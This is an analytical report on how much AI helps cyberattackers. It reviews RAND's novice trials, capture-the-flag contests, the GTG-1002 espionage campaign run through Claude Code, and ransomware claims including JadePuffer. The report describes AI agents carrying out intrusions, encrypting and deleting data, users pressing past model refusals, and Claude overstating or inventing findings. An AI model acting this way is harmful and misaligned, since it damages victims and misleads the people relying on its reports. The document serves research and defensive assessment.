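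On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Across the three chains and the skill tiers, the differences were generally not statistically significant.

### What "not significant" leaves open

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A difference that misses this threshold may be due to luck, but that doesn't show that the AI had no effect, especially in a small trial.

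RAND's summary gives no margin of error for the 18-point difference, so this is a rough estimate. If half of the 157 people were novices, there were about 40 with AI and 40 without. If 48% of the AI group and 30% of the control group finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 39 points. That range includes both no effect and a doubling of the novices' success rate.

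On the same assumptions, a trial of this size would miss a real uplift of 18 points about six times in ten. RAND would have needed around 110 novices in each group to detect it four times out of five. But if chatbots had taken novices from 30% to 80%, the difference would almost certainly have been statistically significant even at the trial's actual size.

The comparison between tiers is even less certain. Novices gained 13 points more than technical participants, but the margin of error on that gap would be about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more, and the data could hardly support a stronger claim.

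Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so they were of little use for comparing the groups. The trial does show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable many beginners to complete a difficult attack in a day, but it cannot rule out rare successes. If none of 40 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have dropped out, they were probably slow, and including their times would understate how much time AI saved the others.

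### Why the first steps gained most

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This is plausible because a beginner's first obstacle is often understanding the task or choosing a tool, and a chatbot can explain both well. Later questions depend more on what the person has found on a specific machine, and the chatbot has only the details the person gives it.

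Help at the start does little for the chain as a whole. Suppose a chain has four steps and half of the people who attempt each step pass it, so about 6% finish. If AI raises the pass rate on the first step to 80% and changes nothing else, 10% finish. The 30-point uplift on that step adds less than 4 points to the share of people who finish the chain.

The early help could matter more outside a laboratory than it did in the trial. Someone who gets past the first step may come back the next day, which an eight-hour trial doesn't allow. RAND partly addresses this by advising companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

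### Refusals and ageing models

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker could have picked a somewhat worse model with weaker safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that freely downloadable models were four months behind the best closed ones.

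Refusals can also change while a trial is running. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started to refuse more because its developer had updated it. A study that lasts months may therefore test several versions of a model under one name.

The newest models in the trial were nine months old when RAND published its results. A similar trial in biology shows why the models' age matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which AI had not helped novices with laboratory work as much as expected. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 did better. The novices were held back partly by their lack of hands-on skill and partly by the quality of the advice, which could improve without the novices learning anything.

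### The same tasks with an agent

In the second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage fees. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding.

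This test of the agent is unusually informative because it has a human baseline. RAND had already watched novices and technical people spend eight hours on the same tasks, and nearly all of them failed the harder ones.

In one run, an AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that companies that only half repair the damage from one attack may be easy to attack again. That worry is reasonable, but the test is also a little less clean because this run did not start where the human participants had started.

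RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, and that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But no novices took part in the repeat, and the researchers who ran the agent knew the challenges. They could tell when a program had frozen, whereas a beginner might wait an hour for it or kill one that was only slow.

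This is a small skill, and a beginner could ask a chatbot for help with it. So most novices who got Claude Code running could probably solve most of these exercises. But "most" could mean 60% or 95%, and finding out would require repeating the trial with novices in charge of the agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice learner who used an agentic security tool and found signs of faster progress, but a study that small cannot establish a success rate.

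Applying the exercise results to real companies is a bigger step. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the attacker is given a target that has a way in and knows the job is done on finding the hidden string. A criminal has to find a vulnerable company, avoid being noticed and turn access into money. Nobody was trying to detect or stop the attacks in RAND's trial. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this, call for tests with active defenders and add that AI may be helping defenders too.

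They argue that Claude Code can now write, on demand, the exploits that script kiddies used to need from more skilled programmers. This claim is narrower than the study's title. The agent therefore adds most where a flaw is known but nobody has published a working exploit. Where a ready-made tool already exists, as it did for the flaw in TalkTalk's website, unskilled attackers could already get in, so the agent helps them less.

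*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a real case in which a beginner used these tools to breach 14 companies. The case proves this can happen, but, as with older attacks, nobody has counted the failed attempts.

### Advice or execution

In RAND's repeat of its trial, the models were newer, they acted instead of only advising, and researchers replaced the volunteers. The two studies cannot show how much each change contributed.

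The newer models account for some of the difference. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the faster rate, half a year of progress makes the tasks about 2.4 times as long.

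A contest at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, gives better evidence on the difference between advice and execution. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people who took part. The contestants had 24 hours for 17 new challenges and could use a chat assistant with a choice of three Claude models. The researchers also ran four AI agents on the same challenges with each of the three models, for 12 combinations in total.

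The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in usage fees. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5, would have come third.

One of the three models, Opus 4.1, was also one of several chatbots used in RAND's trial, which found no significant uplift. In the contest, an agent running on Opus 4.1 scored 4,300 points, which would have put it fifth. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that RAND's volunteers got much less out of their models than the models were capable of.

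Chat logs from the contest show how this happens. Many participants pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and reported the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who read some of the logs thought people were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. An agent runs the commands and reads the output itself, so it sees error messages that a person might forget to report.

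The contest favored the agents in some ways. They had up to three attempts at each challenge, with more money to spend each time, and the second-place score was the best from 12 combinations. An agent also cannot make up for a weak model. The winning agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it used the older Haiku 3.5.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND's trial gave a hint that novices gain more from AI than skilled people do. Headlines about a much larger contest reported the opposite, including IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, ran the contest, called NeuroGrid, over three days in November 2025. In it, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

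The figures in Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* support only part of that. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, 2.84 times in the top quarter of teams, 2.3 times in the top tenth and 1.69 times in the top twentieth. Their advantage in solving challenges was therefore largest when weaker teams were included, as Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* correctly reported. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

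Only the advantage in speed grew with skill. AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved anything, and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%. The "hinders rookies" part comes from a finding that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. But Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a given challenge, so a weak team counts as slow even if AI helped it reach a late solution that it would never have found alone.

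Even the ratio of 3.2 should be read with caution, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged them. Hard challenges that very few human teams solved can therefore have a large influence on the result. A challenge solved by one of the 958 human teams and two of the 120 AI teams would contribute a ratio of 16. The AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and the human teams solved 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 points. On the "easy" challenges, the AI teams solved 20.1% and the human teams 5.9%, which is a larger ratio but a smaller gap.

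A more basic weakness is that teams chose whether to use AI. Those able to connect an agent to the contest may have been more committed or more technical than the rest. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, and some may hardly have tried. Hack The Box also ranked teams by their contest results, not their prior skill. A mediocre team that AI lifted into the top 5% would count as elite, so the ranking cannot show who gained most. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of AI teams and human teams separately, the elite AI group had six teams.

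*Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reports a better-controlled experiment on reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does without its original code. The 24 experts and 24 novices each analysed two programs of similar difficulty and had an AI assistant for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers marked the participants' written explanations out of eight and divided the marks by the minutes spent.

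With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to a level not significantly different from the experts'. The experts' gain was small and not significant. As in RAND's trial, the help was most useful at the start. People who asked the AI all their questions when they first saw a piece of code did better than those who kept coming back to ask more. The AI also misled three participants, who reported a nonexistent flaw after the AI suggested it and spent more than three times as long as average on that code.

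The 98% improvement is uncertain because Basque and colleagues give two figures for the novices' average rate without AI, 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another. The rate with AI was 0.07, so if 0.06 is right, the improvement would be only about a sixth. Their novices also had two years' experience on average, which makes them a poor model for script kiddies. The assistant ran on models such as GPT-4o, which were already old when the results came out.

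In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied people more like the unskilled attackers this report is about. They designed eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might realistically try and split each into steps. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, people with code written by AI got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, gave a 59% chance that a random person with AI code would outdo a random person without it, where 50% would mean no effect. This result was not statistically significant.

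Counting steps instead of completed attacks makes an experiment more sensitive, since someone who gets from step two to step three adds to the result. This may be why Che and colleagues found an overall effect and RAND did not. That effect fits well with RAND's finding that novices gained on the early questions, but it isn't evidence that 2025 models let novices finish attacks.

| Study | Who the less skilled were | What the AI did | Who gained more |
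|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Advised as a chatbot | Novices on the easiest chain, possibly by chance |
| Hack The Box | Low-ranked teams | Acted as an agent under human oversight | Lower-ranked teams in challenges solved, top teams in speed |
| Basque and colleagues | Novices with about two years' experience | Explained code | Novices |
| Che and colleagues | Novices only | Wrote code | Weaker novices |

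Separating speed from success resolves part of the disagreement. AI can only save time for an expert who would have succeeded anyway, but it can help a beginner succeed where they would otherwise have failed. The studies also define "beginner" differently, and skill with AI may matter as well as skill at hacking. In the university contest, 64% of participants with little hacking knowledge but more AI experience reached middling or high scores, while 85% of those who lacked both solved one challenge or none. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so the participants with more AI experience may have known more about security than they reported.

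How much expertise still matters probably depends on whether the AI can finish the task alone. When an agent gets stuck, somebody has to notice and redirect it, which favours people who know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. Those sessions involved general programming, but there is no obvious reason why hacking should be different.

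When the agent does not get stuck, the user's knowledge matters much less, and users who started with the lowest success rate have the most to gain. In under a year, RAND's harder chains went from tasks where agents get stuck to tasks where they don't, and the range of tasks agents can complete has kept growing since. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. If this growth continues, experiments with chatbots from 2025 will be a poor guide to who benefits, and the experiment most worth running is the one RAND left out, in which novices use agents to carry out the tasks.

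## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, the month RAND's trial began, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code to attack real organisations. The company described the campaign two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means four, about 13% of the attempts worked. Nobody outside the group knows how often it succeeded before it had Claude, so we can't tell from this rate how much the AI helped.

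A person began each attack by entering a target into software that the group had built, which divided the work among several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities and prepared ways to exploit them. A person had to approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to a spy.

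Most of the group's tools were publicly available and made for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The group wrote code mainly to connect these tools to Claude.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even so, the company called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work.

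### What the 80–90% is a percentage of

Tactical work means the individual steps of an attack, such as scanning a network or testing a password, but not deciding whom to attack or whether to go on. Anthropic has not always kept to this definition. In a shorter summary under the same title, it wrote that AI had performed 80–90% of "the campaign", with perhaps four to six critical decisions left to people in each attack. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress two more versions in December 2025. He wrote that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign's "tasks", and said in his spoken statement that it had performed 80–90% of the work that had previously required humans (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

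The share of tasks an AI completes doesn't measure how important those tasks are. If ten scans and one decision about which ministry to attack each count as a task, an AI that runs only the scans has done 91% of the tasks, but a spy agency would probably care most about the decision.

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace, volume and patterns of the requests, but it has not published a calculation. A fast stream of requests is good evidence that a program was choosing or at least sending them, because nobody types several commands a second, but it is weaker evidence that the program replaced a skilled person. An ordinary scanner also sends requests faster than anyone can type, and if work is measured by counting actions, the boy who scanned TalkTalk's website did almost none of it himself. Anthropic's summary originally gave a peak of thousands of requests per second, which the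 company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

If anything, the figure looks too low when measured by time. In one of Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time was around 95% in both.

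These short reviews are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the operators had to validate all of Claude's results carefully. A person who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work hasn't checked much of it. The operators may have checked little, or may have done some of the checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it. If they did check results outside Claude, Anthropic's estimate of human effort is too low.

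The estimate also excludes the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had done this work and that it was the hardest part. The estimate doesn't cover what happened afterwards either. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who would have continued the spying.

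Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 30 attacks took six hours of Claude's time and half an hour of a person's. Claude would account for 92% of the hours. If two people had first spent a month building the system, or about 320 hours in total, Claude's share of the whole project would fall to 35%. If the group used the same system to attack 300 targets instead of 30, the share would rise to 79%. A sceptic who counts the preparation and an enthusiast who doesn't can therefore disagree widely about how autonomous the same operation was.

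Anthropic's estimate of the labour saved is a better measure of uplift than the share of tactical work Claude did, because it at least compares the attackers with how they would have performed without AI. Graham told Congress that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, though he called the estimate preliminary. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure.

### The reception

Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the December hearing, suggested that the world might be approaching a "turning point" in how cyber operations are conducted, and Graham agreed. The House Committee on Homeland Security's earlier invitation, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was more careful, describing the operation as "partially autonomous" in its headline.

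Other coverage dropped such qualifications or added errors. Lee's article for the security training organisation SANS, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, called the campaign "the first autonomous AI-powered nation-state attack" and placed its roughly 30 targets in the United States, although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. CyberScoop's article was usefully sceptical about autonomy, but it opens by claiming that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets, most of which the group failed to get into.

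Many security researchers were unimpressed. Some called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Fabrication seems very unlikely, because Graham repeated the main claims under oath and a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which spies get past its safeguards. But his testimony doesn't make the 80–90% figure any more precise, and the other objections were stronger.

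One criticism was the lack of technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own records. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This would have helped those organisations protect themselves, but everyone else had to take the company's word for what happened. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's next big report on misuse did include indicators, so the company may have accepted the criticism.

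Researchers also doubted the degree of autonomy. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to believe because Claude's mistakes needed manual correction. She thought existing automation could have achieved similar savings. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody could tell which tasks AI had done faster than standard tools would have.

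Easterly's question is the most damaging to Anthropic's account because the answer would determine how much uplift Claude gave the attackers. A ten-person team working by hand is a poor baseline if a real espionage group would have scripted much of the work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University told Live Science that state-backed groups had used automation for years.

Those who saw a milestone also had a reasonable case, and it didn't depend on the exact percentage. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but worried that an AI had largely directed the sequence of steps. Claude was reading the results from unfamiliar networks and choosing what to try next, whereas a conventional script follows a path its author foresaw. On this view, the campaign's low success rate was about what one should expect from an early demonstration.

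Anthropic's report supports a claim between these positions. It describes an AI agent carrying out most of the steps in real intrusions, under people who had built its tools, picked its targets and approved its riskier actions. It is defensible to call that "AI-orchestrated", but the company's summary also says "without substantial human intervention", which is defensible only if one ignores the preparation. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* is closer to the evidence. It describes the case as an increase in the effectiveness and throughput of a skilled team. Irregular is a security company that has built tests with Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its conclusion is less dramatic than Anthropic's.

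### What follows from the use of ordinary tools

Beaumont also complained that the group had used off-the-shelf methods that defenders already knew how to detect. He was right about the technique, and Anthropic agreed. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack methods. Anthropic says Claude wrote some exploit code itself, so the tools weren't all ready-made. But the example in the report involves a familiar type of vulnerability, and a professional could have written that code too.

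The objection is much weaker against a claim about scale. Suppose the ten-person estimate is right, and ten people without AI would have attacked the same 30 organisations and got into four. Ten operators with Claude could then attack 300 organisations and get into about 40. There would be ten times as many victims, with no better tools and no higher success rate. In Murray and colleagues' terms, this is a volume uplift of 10 and an efficacy uplift of 1.

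Real attackers' gains might not grow in proportion to the number of break-ins. The best targets may already be on the first list of 30, and somebody has to use what the extra break-ins produce. A spy agency with ten times as much stolen data and no more analysts gains less than ten times as much intelligence, although Claude's sorting of the data might also help with that.

Beaumont also argued that the operational impact "should likely be zero" because existing detection would work. This is fair for organisations that have good detection and staff who respond to the alerts, but not all do. Anthropic says the successful intrusions reached major technology companies and government agencies, which ought to be better defended than most, and that its own monitoring led it to close the accounts. It doesn't say whether any of the victims also noticed the intruders.

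However, sceptics can also argue that people can automate ordinary tools without AI. A group that already has scripts for scanning networks and testing passwords might need three people instead of ten. The labour saving from Claude would then be threefold. But scripts are much worse at deciding what to do with an unfamiliar database or which stolen documents matter, and Anthropic reports that Claude did both. So Claude probably saved more labour than Mitrokotsa allows. The published evidence is not enough to work out how much more, because Anthropic has not said what tools its hypothetical ten people would have had.

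### Simple attacks and the Sonnet 4.5 system card

Some online commentators noticed that Anthropic's report on the campaign contrasted awkwardly with the system card it had published six weeks earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model. In the *System Card* (2025), Anthropic wrote that feedback from its testers suggested the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations", and the commentators quoted this accurately. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the campaign, so the hackers had presumably been using an older and weaker model. If that model could run a mostly autonomous campaign, the card seems to have underestimated Sonnet 4.5.

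One reply is that the card may have been right about advanced operations, but this provides little safety as long as many organisations are vulnerable to simple attacks. Public penetration-testing tools are fairly easy to learn, so a model far less skilled than the best human hackers can still use them well enough to break into some organisations. A test that shows a model failing at expert tasks would then miss most of the danger.

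The first part of this argument fits the baseline well, as the TalkTalk and Uber breaches show. But if simple attacks are easy enough for a mediocre model, they are also easy enough for many people, who could carry them out before the model existed. Showing that the model adds to existing harm, and not only that it can do harm, requires showing that attackers were short of something it supplies. GTG-1002 was most plausibly short of labour, while a beginner might be short of knowledge or patience.

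The reply also defends only the part of Anthropic's sentence about advanced operations. The testers had doubted whether the model could conduct "mostly-autonomous" operations too, and a simple attack can still be autonomous. One of the three dangers Anthropic was tracking was a dramatic rise in lower-consequence attacks, such as ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, so its attention was not limited to elite hacking.

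A better explanation for the contrast is that the testers and the hackers used Claude differently. Anthropic's most realistic tests used simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, which the model had to attack through a basic command line with standard tools. On four of the networks, at least one Claude model captured something valuable. On five others, no model did in any attempt, which Anthropic took as a sign of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run a mostly autonomous operation from start to finish. GTG-1002 did not ask Claude to do that. The group had special software to track each attack, and people who could discard a bad result before it affected the next step.

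The hackers could also fail against most of their targets and still succeed as spies. A spy who gets nothing from 26 targets out of 30 still gets something from the other four, so getting nothing from five networks out of nine matters less in espionage than in a test, where it looks like a serious weakness.

Anthropic had partly anticipated this. It warned elsewhere in the card that better supporting software, looser limits on computing and repeated attempts might already get considerably more out of the model than its tests had measured. It also expected later models to improve, "potentially quite quickly". Irregular's private tests support that expectation. The leading models' success rate on its hard challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn.

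The card's conclusion was therefore narrower than it sounded. Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't run a whole operation alone under the conditions of the test, but a skilled group with its own software could use a similar model to do most of the work. For a reader worried about real attackers, the second fact was at least as important as the first. Anthropic's staff were already investigating the campaign when the card came out, and they may have thought the wording was still accurate because people had supervised the attacks. The card would have been more informative if it had said how much supervision they had in mind.

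### What the case says about beginners

Although an unskilled attacker could download most of the tools used in this campaign, Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group using them. Klein and Graham cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known groups, targets that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a national holiday.

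Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built its own system instead of using an American company's model, which was likely to expose it. She wondered whether the hackers had wanted to be seen. Graham thought they had used Claude because it was among the best models available. Either could be right, but the answer has little effect on the baseline. Whoever the hackers worked for, they had written software to coordinate many copies of an AI agent across dozens of targets and ran their own concealed network, which takes abilities a script kiddie doesn't have.

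The case is therefore evidence of what Claude could do for experts in 2025. Graham told Congress much the same, that models could now uplift "dedicated, sophisticated groups". Anthropic's written report went further and suggested that less experienced and less well-funded groups could "potentially" carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign is weak support for that prediction because nobody inexperienced took part, though the prediction may have been a good one. The company also left out what the operation cost and how well the targets were defended. Both are on the earlier list of questions, and the answers would help in judging whether a less capable group could repeat the operation.

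Beginners could catch up if the models improve until they no longer need special software, or if somebody publishes the software. RAND's repeat of its trial, in which Claude Code solved every exercise without special software, suggests that the first change was well under way by the spring of 2026. Building the software was the hardest part of the campaign for GTG-1002, but running a finished copy might take no more skill than running Mirai did after Paras Jha posted its source code.

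## Ransomware headlines, from false alarms to JadePuffer

Most businesses are more likely to be attacked by a ransomware gang than by a spy agency. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also steal the data first and threaten to publish it. Attackers don't need to write the malware. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers rent it out, usually with a payment site, and take a share of each ransom. Their customers, called affiliates, have to get into the victim's network themselves, often using stolen passwords or known vulnerabilities.

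The baseline for any claim that AI now runs ransomware is therefore an affiliate working without AI. Since the rented product already handles encryption and payment, AI could add the most to the break-in. Such claims made headlines four times between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

### The 80% figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

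They listed the gangs they believed used AI and counted every attack by those gangs. If a gang had used a chatbot once to polish a phishing email, they could count all its attacks that year.

The 80.83% figure also covers only ten large gangs. The 2,811 "recorded ransomware events" are exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks that the paper lists for those gangs, and the 2,272 supposedly AI-enabled ones are the sum for eight of them. The figure is therefore the eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' attacks, not of all ransomware attacks. The paper also describes a "dramatic surge" in attacks over 2023 and 2024, but in its own table the ten gangs' total rose from 2,751 to 2,811, or about 2%.

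They never explained how they had decided that a gang used AI. Their examples of AI-powered attacks include WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, was among those who mocked the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Kevin Beaumont, who would soon criticise Anthropic's espionage report too, objected that the government advisories it cited as evidence did not mention AI. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, Techzine reported. By then others had repeated the number as fact, including Sivesind (2025), who wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

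Beaumont was right about the paper. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes his argument that break-ins still began with stolen credentials and unpatched devices, which fits the breach statistics. But his conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" was too strong even then, because Anthropic had already reported a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several ransomware variants, as Infosecurity Magazine noted. Still, nobody had evidence that AI was behind most attacks.

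### PromptLock and Google's malware list

The antivirus company ESET (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Here, "AI-powered" meant that the program used a language model to write some of its code as it ran. ESET's evidence was a set of samples uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files.

Researchers at New York University (NYU) had built the program to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack for someone with no coding knowledge, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They had uploaded the prototype themselves, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. It does not work outside a laboratory, but its lead author, Md Raz, warned in NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered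 ransomware* that criminals were probably developing something similar.

ESET added a correction but kept the word "first". The word is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but most readers of the headline probably imagined a crime. An affiliate would have had no use for PromptLock, because rented ransomware also encrypts and steals files, and it works on real victims.

In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence researchers described five malware families that involved language models. Most sent requests to a model while running. Only one, PromptLock, was ransomware, and Google labelled it a proof of concept. Another family, meant to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, was still experimental. Critics, again including Beaumont, replied that the samples were weak and used familiar methods, and that ordinary security software could easily detect them.

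The critics had a good case that the malware was poor, although Google had seen three of the five programs in real operations, including one it linked to Russian state hackers targeting Ukraine. But poor AI malware is weak evidence about what AI agents can do. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed the same month, Claude mostly ran ordinary tools that people had written, so their quality did not depend on the model.

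### What happened in the JadePuffer attack

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published the fourth claim on 1 July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) described an extortion attack that an AI agent had driven "end-to-end", and judged it to be the first documented case of what he called agentic ransomware. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the unknown operator, though many reports use it for the AI.

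The agent first broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a known vulnerability that let outsiders run their own code on it. It collected passwords and keys, then moved on to the real target, a company's production database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted entire databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code in the attack.

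| Part of the attack | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | A person |
| Setting up the attacker's own servers | A person |
| Obtaining the database administrator's password | Unknown, probably a person |
| Breaking into the first server and searching it | The agent |
| Taking over the target's configuration service | The agent |
| Encrypting and deleting data | The agent |
| Writing the ransom note | The agent |
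| Choosing the payment address | Unknown |
| Copying the victim's databases elsewhere | Possibly nobody |

The account of the person's role comes mainly from Clark's interview in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The most important uncertainty is where the password came from. Sysdig did not see the agent find it, and CyberScoop took this to mean that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. If so, somebody had already done much of the work of getting into the target.

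There is good evidence that a language model was choosing the steps. The code was full of comments explaining why each action was worthwhile, which people seldom write in commands they will use once. After one failed login, the agent worked out the cause and sent a correct fix 31 seconds later. An ordinary script can retry just as fast, but the agent found a suitable fix for each of several unrelated failures. In sessions weeks apart, it also acted on a piece of ordinary text planted for it to find. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so a person may still have been watching and approving the larger decisions.

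The target was badly defended. Its owner had left the database's administrator account and the configuration service reachable from the internet. The agent attacked the configuration service through a login flaw published in 2021 and a default key public since 2020. Clark calls this "neglected internet-facing infrastructure" and says that none of the techniques was novel. His references to planted text and to a "jail" that logged the agent's files suggest that the first server was a decoy, although he does not say so outright. If it was, it may have been even easier to break into, and getting in would prove little about the attacker's ability. A decoy would also explain why Sysdig has such a detailed record.

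The attack failed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from memory. The address also belongs to a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it. The agent's code contained a comment that the deleted databases had been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

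A rented ransomware kit would normally have handled the key and the payment. Attackers had also been holding exposed databases to ransom for years, and Clark mentions contact addresses that such campaigns reused across thousands of victims. JadePuffer had one known victim. The agent added the work that a rented kit leaves to the affiliate, which is moving between machines and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

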